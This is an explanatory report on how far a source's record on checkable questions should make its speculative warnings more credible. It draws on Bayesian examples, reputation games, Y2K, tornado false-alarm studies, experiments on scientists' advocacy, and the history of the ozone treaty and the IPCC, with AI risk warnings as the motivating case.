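# Can a track record on verifiable problems buy credibility for speculative AI risk claims?

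## What a track record can and cannot show

Some organisations that warn of danger from artificial intelligence (AI) also do work that outsiders can check. METR, a non-profit in California, tests AI models and publishes, for many of them, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Other researchers can check these figures fairly soon by running similar tests. Suppose METR now tells a legislator that models a few years off might escape human control. No test available today can settle that. The legislator has to decide how much METR's good measurements should count in favour of believing the warning. Officials have faced much the same decision with weather forecasters, climate scientists, nuclear strategists and epidemiologists.

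The decision involves two questions: whether a good record on checkable matters makes a later, uncheckable warning more likely to be true, and whether it leads people to believe the warning and act on it. The answers can differ. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A "reputational expert" is someone whom many people take for an expert, rightly or wrongly. People may ignore an organization that deserves trust, or listen to one because of a record that proves rather little.

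In this report, a *track record is* the list of a source's past claims that somebody has checked, both right and wrong. A *verifiable problem* is one whose answer others can check within a few years, by measurement, replication or outcome. A *speculative claim* is about a danger that has not occurred and that nobody can yet test directly, though the claim may still be true. *Credibility* is how far an audience believes a source, whether or not it should. *Influence* is a change in belief, access to decision-makers or action that one can trace to the source. *Transfer* means that reliability or trust carries over from one kind of question to another, and it presents most of the difficulty.

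### A worked example

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a track record counts as evidence. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

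In a simple model with two kinds of source, a sound source answers checkable questions correctly 90% of the time and an ordinary source 60% of the time, and a listener starts at even odds between them. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the source is sound by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Eight correct answers out of eight multiply the odds by 1.5^8, or about 25.6, which gives a probability of 96%. A wrong answer shifts the odds more than a correct one does, dividing them by four (0.4/0.1), so seven correct answers and one wrong one give a probability of 81%.

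The source then raises an alarm about a long-range danger that the listener had thought 5% likely. To decide how much to revise that estimate, the listener needs a second set of assumptions, about how likely a source is to raise such an alarm when the danger is real and when it is not. Suppose a sound source raises the alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, while an ordinary source raises it with probability 0.5 either way, so its alarm carries no information.

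If the source has no record, the listener still thinks it equally likely to be ordinary or sound. The probability of an alarm is then 0.65 if the danger is real (the average of 0.8 and 0.5) and 0.35 if it is not. The ratio is 1.86, so an alarm raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 9%. After eight hits out of eight, the alarm probabilities become 0.79 and 0.21, the ratio is 3.7, and an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 16%.

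So the record is worth something like seven percentage points. That could matter a good deal to a decision, since a government might spend heavily to avoid a 16% chance of catastrophe and shrug at a smaller one. But the result responds very unevenly to changes in the assumptions:

| Record on checkable questions | Chance that a sound source raises the alarm, if the danger is real / if it is not | Danger after the alarm |
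|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 / 0.2 | 9% |
| 8 hits in 8 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 16% |
| 16 hits in 16 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 17% |
| 8 hits in 8 | 0.8 / 0.05 | 38% |
| 8 hits in 8 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 7% |
| 8 hits in 8 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 5% |

Doubling the length of the record raises the probability of danger by about one percentage point, and even a listener who was certain that the source was sound would stop at 17%. The result depends almost entirely on the pair of numbers in the middle column, and the eight hits provide no evidence about those numbers because they came from a different kind of question. If skill does not transfer, a sound source's alarm is as uninformative as anybody else's, and the probability stays at 5%. It also stays at 5% if the source would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real, which is a fair worry about any organisation that exists to warn.

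A general ability to sort good claims from bad could justify 0.8 and 0.2. The blog post *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half in jest, finding the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when that view was unpopular, and investing in whatever company they recommend. If the ability exists, it should work on share prices as well as on prehistoric migration. There is surely some truth in the idea, since someone who handles evidence carefully in one subject will probably not turn careless in the next. But in the example above, being right about one old controversy multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and much expert skill is specific to a subject, built up through years of correction by a particular kind of result.

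A track record better supports a new claim when the same method produced both. People believe astronomers about an eclipse a century away because the same calculation correctly predicted last year's. Researchers measure present AI models by building tasks and scoring the results, but a warning that humans will lose control of AI also depends on premises those measurements did not test, about how later models will behave and what safeguards their makers will use. Whether people who forecast accurately over short periods also have sounder long-range views is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to measure among AI forecasters.

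### A truthful record and an unknown motive

The example also assumed that the source reports what it believes. Real listeners have to judge competence and intention together. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, model a listener who judges both while also trying to work out the truth. A main prediction of the model is that the listener needs some shared knowledge as an anchor. Verifiable problems supply such an anchor, but it may not be a firm one, because a source planning to deceive can also tell the truth about them.

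The economist Joel Sobel modeled that worry in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the receiver cannot tell which. In each of several rounds, the sender makes a report, and the receiver acts on it and then learns whether it was true. A false report is as easy to make as a true one, so the receiver can judge the sender only by past conduct.

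A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy chooses in each round whether to lie. Lying brings an immediate gain, which is larger when more is at stake and when the receiver is more trusting, but the receiver will discover the lie and stop listening. Telling the truth gives up that gain but preserves the enemy's influence for later rounds. The enemy does better by being truthful while the current stakes are small compared with those still to come. Once a round is worth more than all the influence the enemy has left to protect, it does better to lie, or in Sobel's phrase, to "cash in on his reputation".

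Suppose, as a simplified case, that three rounds carry a stake of 1 and a fourth carries a stake of 10. An enemy who lies in the first round gains 1 but loses the chance to gain 10 in the fourth, so an enemy reports truthfully in the first three rounds, just as a friend does. The likelihood ratio of three true reports is therefore exactly 1, and the receiver enters the fourth round knowing no more about the sender's motive than at the start. If the early stakes had been high enough that an enemy would have lied half the time, three true reports would have multiplied the odds that the sender is a friend by eight.

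A track record is weak evidence of a source's motives when the checked questions were minor compared with what the source stands to gain later, or when a lie about them would quickly have come to light. It is stronger evidence when telling the truth went against the source's interests, for example when the source published results that embarrassed its funders or withdrew a claim that had been winning it attention. In both cases the record is still evidence of competence, because a source has to know the truth to report it, whatever its motives.

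Speculative claims make matters worse for the receiver. In Sobel's model, the enemy is restrained because the receiver learns after each round whether the report was true. A warning about an event decades away, or about one that might leave nobody able to check it, delays that discovery indefinitely. Even on shorter-term questions, the outcome may not reveal whether the sender was honest. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to senders whose own information is noisy, such as market insiders and financial gurus. A false report may then be an honest mistake, and an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". The same difficulty applies to anyone who issues forecasts as probabilities, honest or not, since a 70% forecast that fails does not show bad faith or even bad judgement.

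Starting with small questions and moving on to large ones does not show that a body plans to mislead people later. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related game in which the receiver is the one whose motives are in doubt and the players can choose the stakes of each round. It finds that when the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best by starting with low stakes and letting them grow, because the prospect of bigger decisions later gives a biased receiver a reason to behave well early on. People acting in good faith would often proceed in this order too, so the order is poor evidence either way.

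Honest sources also have a problem, because listeners discount a warning that a biased source would give too. Stephen Morris models this in *Political Correctness* (2001). The adviser has good but imperfect information, and may either share the decision-maker's aims or be biased towards one recommendation, here called "danger". Morris solves a two-round version starting from the last round, when the adviser has no reputation left to protect. In that round, an honest adviser reports truthfully and a biased one reports danger whatever the facts. Suppose honest advisers are right 90% of the time and the listener gives even odds that this adviser is honest. A report of danger then raises the listener's probability of danger from 50% to only 63%. If the listener is 96% confident that the adviser is honest, the same report raises it to 87%. A report of safety fully convinces the listener that the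 adviser is honest, since a biased one would never give it.

A good reputation is therefore valuable in the last round, which distorts what advisers report in the first. Reporting danger in the first round lowers an adviser's standing even if the danger turns out to be real, because biased advisers report danger more often. An honest adviser who wants to be heard later is tempted to report safety even when the evidence points to danger. Morris shows that if the later round matters enough, the first-round reports carry no information. A long run of unalarming statements can come from a careful reading of the facts or from fear of looking like an alarmist, and an outsider will struggle to tell which.

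### How a layperson can judge experts

In economic models, the listener receives a series of reports, each checked on time. Goldman asks what a novice can do when two putative experts disagree, and he lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials such as degrees), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He suggests that track records may be the best evidence a novice has.

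Goldman argues that a novice can use an expert's track record, even though checking whether the expert was right seems to take the knowledge that the novice lacks. A statement can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and within it at another. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on the day will know. If somebody repeatedly makes such predictions and they repeatedly come true, the novice can infer that this person has information and methods that others lack, without learning what they are. Repairs work the same way, since a customer can tell that the air conditioning runs again. Luck is an implausible explanation when there were many possible answers, so a doctor who picks the effective drug out of thousands has shown more than someone who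 called a coin toss.

An expert's track record can also give a novice reason to trust other people. Goldman argues that it is reasonable to expect comparable skill in people a proven expert has trained. A proven expert can also vouch for people whose records the novice has never seen.

The argument is harder to apply to speculative claims. Goldman's novice verifies expertise "in a certain domain" from a record within that domain, so somebody still has to judge whether a measurement and a warning belong to the same domain. The method also works only once the predicted event can be observed, like the eclipse in Santa Fe. A warning about a danger that has never occurred cannot be checked this way, or can be checked only when it is too late to help. Goldman concedes that even in ordinary disputes, a novice will only occasionally know the records of the people arguing; a juror, for example, cannot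 leave the courtroom to look them up.

The listener must then rely on the other four kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. Novices can seldom assess expert arguments directly, and although they can notice when one side never manages to answer the other, a well-coached speaker may look better informed than a good scientist. Agreement among experts adds evidence only if their judgements are at least partly independent. Goldman uses the same likelihood ratios as above to show that a second opinion adds nothing if the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Two sources known to be sound, judging independently, would raise the 5% danger in the worked example to 46%, but if the second only repeated the first, the figure would be 17%. Credentials amount to agreement with the people who award them. A petition with hundreds of signatures,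 or a field with many professors, may therefore represent far fewer separate judgements than it appears to.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because no colleague will point it out. He notes that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders. Researchers who study a danger have this incentive, and so do firms that would profit if people ignored it.

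Goldman's successors have mostly kept his strategy of judging the speaker rather than the issue. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that settling the issue for oneself is unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage, but still argues for abandoning the problem as Goldman framed it. Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, challenges most writers' assumption that records would be a good guide if people could see and assess them. In her computer model, simulated scientists estimate how often a weighted coin lands heads. They toss it, revise their beliefs with varying amounts of error, and have full access to one another's past accuracy. In one version they rank their colleagues but rely on their own data. In the other they also average in the beliefs of the colleagues with the best records. The second community ended up less accurate and worse at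 recognising its own best members, because it converged too early on the opinions of a few.

The model is very simple, and Huang does not suggest that records are useless. But once people defer to whoever has the best record and copy that person's judgments, their later successes and failures are partly not their own, so it is harder to infer individual skill from them. This is relevant to any small field whose members all read the same few authors.

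### Misses that nobody remembers

Outside a simulation, the record that reaches an audience is rarely complete. Sources advertise their successes, journalists seek out the person who predicted the last crisis, and people forget failed predictions. If the source with eight hits also had four forgotten misses, each miss would divide the odds that the source is sound by four, and the probability would fall from 96% to 9%. A listener who knows only about the hits is reasoning correctly from an incomplete list.

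Selection can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make eight checkable predictions, and only 10 of them are sound. About 4 of the sound ones will get all eight right, and so will about 17 of the ordinary ones, by luck. A commentator picked afterwards for a perfect record therefore has roughly a one in five chance of being sound. The even odds at the start of the worked example assumed a source chosen before the results came in.

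Huang also mentions distortions in the other direction. A leading scientist who works only on very hard questions may have a worse record than a mediocre one who sticks to easy ones, and an expert who speaks publicly mainly about controversial matters will give outsiders a skewed sample of their beliefs. A fair comparison needs each expert's complete record and some idea of how hard the questions were.

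### Warnings that people heed

Warnings are hard to score because a correct one can look like a *false alarm*, a warning that is not followed by the event it predicted. If people heed a correct warning and remove the danger, the event does not happen, so there is no disaster to show that the warning was right. This is called the *prevention paradox*.

The standard example is the repair of computers before the year 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 a machine might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop. US President Bill Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs. About a year before the date, 59% of respondents to a Time/CNN poll cited by Newsday were somewhat or very concerned. Down To Earth reports estimates that preparation cost around US$300 billion. The problems that occurred when the date arrived were minor.

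Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated, perhaps to create work for programmers. They had a decent argument, since South Korea, Russia and many small businesses had done little and nothing much happened to them. But according to an article in The Conversation, those who prepared protected those who did not, because suppliers sent corrected software all over the world, and code reviews and preparedness exercises had found ample evidence of serious trouble ahead.

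A quiet New Year's Day is weak evidence for choosing between these accounts, because it was likely under both. Evidence from before the date is more useful. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that the consultancy Gartner had expected about 30% of failures to occur before 2000, as computers began making calculations about later dates. No serious incidents appeared during 1999. Because of this, a minority of sceptics correctly predicted, before the date, that little would happen even to schools, businesses and whole countries that had barely prepared, and they advised fixing things when they broke. Shared repairs explain the lack of serious failures well for standard software, which a supplier could correct for everyone, but less well for programs that an office had written for itself. On balance, the fault was real and the repairs prevented some failures, but the forecasts of general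 breakdown were much too high.

The case suggests how to score a warning that people heeded. Evaluators can check what happened to those who ignored it, allowing for any protection they received from others. They can also check whether inspectors found the fault before it did harm, and whether the source had named an early sign that would appear if it was right. Without such evidence, the warning counts as neither a success nor a failure, and a source that counts it as a success is claiming credit it hasn't earned. If sources could do this, no false alarm could damage a record, because its author could always say that the warning had worked.

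### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a weather service, a climate panel, a nuclear think tank, a pandemic body or an AI company. The Year 2000 warnings illustrate the kind of answer each question needs.

1. **What had others checked?** In 1999, the fault itself. Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and see what the program did.
2. **What did the source claim later?** That the faults would cause widespread failures at the same moment, a claim about scale that no test of a single machine could settle.
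3. **What influence followed, on belief, access or action?** A worried public, a presidential council and a repair bill in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **What else could explain that influence?** A deadline that everyone could read off a calendar, firms with repairs to sell, and a fault so easy to demonstrate that the person giving the warning hardly needed a track record.

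## Tornado warnings and experiments on trust

Few sources of warnings have a record as complete as the US National Weather Service's. Each tornado warning covers a specific area and period, so forecasters soon know whether a tornado touched down there, and they count the results. They use the same methods to make the same kind of claim each time, so the problem of transfer hardly arises. The prevention paradox hardly arises either, because taking shelter does not stop a tornado. The remaining question is whether the warnings still influence people after many false alarms, so that they take shelter.

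### The false-alarm ratio

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of US tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado, a share called the *false-alarm ratio*, and that forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. So for every 100 warnings, roughly 25 precede a tornado, and about 11 other tornadoes arrive without a warning.

Tornado warnings that are wrong three times in four can still be informative, because tornadoes are rare. Suppose a county has a one in 10,000 chance of a tornado in any given hour. A warning that is right one time in four raises that chance to 25%, which multiplies the odds by more than 3,000. The share of warnings that are false alarms is therefore a poor guide to skill unless one also knows how rare tornadoes are and how many the forecasters missed. That share also depends on what counts as a false alarm. In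 *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes and colleagues (2007) object that the official measure groups near misses with complete failures.

### Deaths, injuries and shelter

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the US with different false-alarm ratios. They used a regression model to hold constant factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas). The result held when they drew the areas differently or measured the ratio over other periods.

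Forecasters can catch more tornadoes by warning on weaker evidence, but they then issue more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from longer notice, so the Weather Service could not save lives simply by requiring more or less evidence before it warns.

However, casualty records do not show who took shelter, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may differ in ways the model left out. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) note that earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no effect of false alarms on behaviour. Between 2008 and 2010, they telephoned households within about a month of 17 storms or warnings and completed 804 interviews. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to have acted on the latest warning. They estimated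 that a false-alarm ratio ten points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. Having a family emergency plan raised those odds as much as a drop of nearly 40 points in the ratio.

The researchers rightly urge caution about this result. The response rate was 11%. The ratio could vary only among the 17 places, and the model did not adjust for each storm's strength, so a few violent tornadoes in places with good records might have produced the same pattern.

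Lim and colleagues found no such effect. In 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 people online in 12 southeastern states and used postcodes to match each person to their county's warning record over the previous five years. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. But nearly everyone in the sample lived in a county with a poor record, so the ratio varied rather little. It averaged about 87%, and some 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

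Neither group of respondents knew the forecasters' record well. Lim's participants guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms. Almost two-thirds of Trainor's participants rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of their counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. Nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was false, which helps explain why people know so little about the record. In Trainor's interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer. Their trust may affect how they remember the record as much as it depends on the record. People also don't seem to resent false alarms much. Lim's participants mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time.

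False alarms probably reduce sheltering somewhat, though the size of the effect is uncertain and household circumstances seem to matter more. If the effect is real, it probably does not depend on people knowing the forecasters' track record.

### False alarms in the laboratory

An experiment can vary false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to play the manager of a company that salts roads. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads bare cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. A 20% chance of losing $5,000 costs $1,000 on average, so salting saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

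Most participants also received advice from a computer program. The researchers set the program to recommend salt at a different threshold for each group, which changed the number of false alarms. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results from 354 students. Eighteen of the 60 nights were freezing.

| Program recommends salt if the chance of freezing is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights without a recommendation | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
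|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of a group that never received it. The best possible advice, at the 20% threshold, was a false alarm 64% of the time. Students trusted the program least when it gave the most false alarms. In the last row, the program failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students' trust did not fall, but they no longer followed the advice. An adviser who seldom gives warnings could apparently keep people's trust while being of little use to them.

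Some students also saw the probability of freezing. At the 20% threshold, this lowered the average expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991 and raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% without showing the probability made no significant difference to cost or compliance. Presumably a student who has read "25%" does not take a mild night as proof that the forecast was wrong. This is a reason to put probabilities on warnings of all kinds, but the students had 60 nights to learn whether the probabilities were accurate. Someone who hears a single warning about a distant danger can't check its probability that way.

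### Shapes and politics

The road-salting program gave advice on only one subject. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when people learn how skilled someone is at one thing and what opinions they hold about another. They asked Americans online to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so there was no rule to discover. Participants also answered political questions. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four "sources", which were computer programs presented as earlier participants.

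Two sources got 80% of the shapes right and two got 50%, no better than guessing. Within each pair, one source agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and the other on 20%. Participants saw each source classify 20 shapes. A source with 80% accuracy is about 47 times as likely as one that guesses to get 16 of 20 right, so anybody who kept score could tell them apart. Participants then sorted new shapes, with a bonus for doing well, and chose which source to consult. With no preference, they would have picked each one 25% of the time.

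| Source | First experiment (97 people) | Second experiment (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same politics, accurate | 33% | 33% |
| Same politics, guessing | 30% | 27% |
| Opposite politics, accurate | 24% | 23% |
| Opposite politics, guessing | 13% | 18% |

Participants gave some weight to accuracy, but in the first experiment they consulted a like-minded guesser more often than an accurate opponent. When the same team repeated the experiment with small changes, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance, though participants again rated the guesser as more competent. The selection of participants may have enlarged the effect. Of the 154 people who began the first experiment, only the 97 who correctly identified which sources were more similar to them went on to the second stage, and they did not also have to identify which sources were good at the shape task.

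In this study, politics affected judgments about shapes. An organisation that hopes its measurements will make people believe a contested warning needs something closer to the reverse, and Marks and colleagues found only a hint of that. In their first experiment, participants rated a politically like-minded source as slightly more similar to themselves when it was good at shapes (81 against 77 on a 100-point scale), but skill did not help a source with opposing politics. They did not test whether skill at shapes made anyone's political opinions more persuasive.

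### Scientists who take a position

A source with a good record might also lose credibility by telling people what to do. People seem not to mind this when asked about it in general terms. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, most respondents in most countries wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking.

Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed more than 1,200 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post, as one of the team recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. They made Wilson a meteorologist because earlier studies had found that people trust weather forecasters, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. In some versions of the post he only described recent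 evidence, and in others he urged action in general or a particular policy. His credibility held up when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants, and fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

So what a scientist recommends seems to matter more than whether the scientist recommends anything. The same group extended the work to flu, marijuana and severe weather in *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues. But Wilson's post was a mild test, since participants rated every version as more scientific than political. Conservatives also found him less credible whether he advocated or not. The research plan for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in which messages about the need to change behaviour or policy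 lowered trust in climate scientists.

In the past two years, researchers have tested both milder and stronger forms of advocacy. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor who wrote it more credible when he urged them to remove their tiles than when he kept to the facts, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But they were no more likely to feel called to act, so the survey found no gain in his influence.

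In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) described protests against oil and gas drilling to 2,856 Americans. They predicted that a scientist's endorsement or participation would reduce support for drilling, but it did not. Scientists who joined the protest were not detectably less credible than those who only endorsed it, but the study had no comparison with a scientist who did neither.

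*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in two American experiments. Among 491 participants, a scientist who attended rallies seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. Among 636 others, a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience was held in lower regard than one who only taught and did research, and participants also trusted that scientist's field less. These negative effects were small. Each participant read about both scientists in turn, which may have made the contrast sharper than in ordinary life.

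### From individuals to institutions

Dr Wilson was one man with no history, but most bodies that warn of large dangers are institutions with supporters, critics and a past, and they may have more to lose. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes a 2023 experiment on the journal *Nature*, which had endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. The endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature* among Donald Trump's supporters, who also asked for fewer of its articles on whether COVID-19 vaccines worked and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only a little. By taking a position on the election, the journal lost readers on vaccines, where its record was far more relevant. However, endorsing a candidate is an extreme case, and a warning about a danger need not take a party's side.

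Long time spans are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Marks's participants judged a source within a single online session, and Wilson's readers responded to one post. A real institution may spend ten years building a record and wait another thirty to learn whether its warning was right, while its staff, funders and audience all change. The harms were also familiar. People in Alabama know what a tornado does, and Americans had been hearing about climate change for decades before they read Dr Wilson's post. But people who read experimental messages about extinction from AI have no past case to compare it with.

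A closer test would have a source build a record over months, have it warn of something nobody has seen, and compare how people respond with how they respond to the same warning from a newcomer. Climate scientists, nuclear strategists and epidemiologists have all done something like the first two steps, but without a newcomer for comparison.

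## Climate science: from the ozone treaty to the IPCC

The scientists who warned about the ozone layer had no record of successful ozone forecasts when governments acted on their advice in 1987. Climate scientists now have more than thirty years of published forecasts, most of them fairly good. In January 2026 the United States nevertheless announced that it would leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses their research for governments. Many of the same people and organisations built both efforts, so comparing them helps show how much a forecasting record matters.

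### The ozone hypothesis

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made compounds that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and to clean electronics. They were popular partly because they were neither poisonous nor flammable and so seemed safe. Richard Benedick, formerly the chief US negotiator of the ozone treaty, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that CFCs had passed the usual industrial tests and that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up.

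In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying exhaust from NASA rockets, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. The stratosphere seemed to contain very little chlorine, but a year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine.

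Chemists could test individual reactions in a laboratory, but they needed computer models to forecast what would happen to the whole ozone layer. The forecasts changed whenever modellers refined them, sometimes contradicting earlier ones. In 1984 NASA and other agencies brought together about 150 scientists from several countries, who produced an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages. In 1985 a British team at Halley Bay in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level, which no model had predicted. According to Benedick, the team had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic, and software that processed satellite data had been rejecting such low readings as errors.

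When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFC production, the claim that CFCs would expose people to dangerous radiation was still speculative and had little direct evidence behind it. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss at existing emissions for at least another twenty years. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

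About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone hole so far. In March 1988 an international panel that had re-examined the older measurements concluded that ozone over the populated north had declined slightly but significantly between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says these findings put the role of CFCs beyond dispute. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann disagrees. His *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) describes a consensus that ozone was declining, but not on the cause. On either account, the models had predicted too little damage. Governments later extended the treaty from eight chemicals to more than 90.

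The Antarctic measurements also show how a good record can mislead. Chlorine there had roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, without any visible effect on ozone. Anyone who forecast during those decades that CFCs would do no harm would have been right every year until ozone levels collapsed.

### Why governments signed

Benedick credits the scientists, who built a common body of data and then worked closely with officials. He also insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the scientific case, so that opponents could not use exaggerations against it. Some opponents inside the Reagan administration suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped lead President Reagan to support strong controls.

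Benedick is describing his own success, and others explain it differently. Grundmann points out that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available. The United States had partly banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and American producers complained that this gave their European rivals an advantage. An international treaty would remove that advantage. An American industry coalition accepted international controls in September 1986, a year before the treaty was signed. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* similarly argues that progress on alternatives made political action easier.

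The commercial explanation is convincing, but the scientists also mattered. Rowland was an early advocate of the spray-can ban, and without the 1974 hypothesis there would have been no reason for one. In 1977, Congress also lowered the standard of proof by allowing regulators to act on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. The scientists influenced both belief and action by offering a plausible mechanism and a careful account of what they didn't know, though their advice was also unusually cheap to follow.

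### What passed from ozone to climate

In the summer of 1987, while preparing for the final talks in Montreal, Benedick recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate change, similar to the arrangements for ozone. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which had sponsored the ozone assessments, would sponsor it. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, hoped to repeat the ozone sequence of a general convention followed by a treaty with binding cuts. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who had led ozone assessments at NASA, later chaired the IPCC.

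The methods used for ozone transferred well to climate science, where large international teams again reviewed the published research every few years and stated what they agreed on. People also expected governments to act, as they had in Montreal, once scientists presented a consensus. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), Grundmann describes the ozone treaty as a "role model and trigger" for the climate dispute, but in his later article he argues that it was a poor model.

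His reason is that the two problems differ in kind. Governments could phase out CFCs and measure success by how much chlorine was left in the air. Carbon dioxide comes from most of what an industrial economy does, every country produces it, and people disagree about how much warming is tolerable and which remedies they want. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem and climate a "wicked" one, borrowing the terms from planning theory. Cheap solar power has made the two problems more alike since he wrote, but his main point stands. Climate scientists could have been as credible as ozone scientists and still have achieved less, because they were asking for much more.

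### A panel of governments

Climate scientists already had an advisory body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up after a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria. Each sponsor nominated two of its six members, according to Tora Skodvin in *Origin and Design*, though Benedick calls them "largely self-selected" and a close observer compared them to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations. Few governments felt bound by what they wrote. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it.

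Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, saw a similar difficulty in poorer countries, telling a colleague that many of them did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. American agencies disagreed about how serious climate change was and whether to regulate. They compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism", whose members would be states. Skodvin thinks one likely motive was to control any discussion of cutting emissions. Benedick recalls that some officials with a record of opposing environmental measures liked the idea for that reason, while environmental groups feared that politics would distort the science. WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988.

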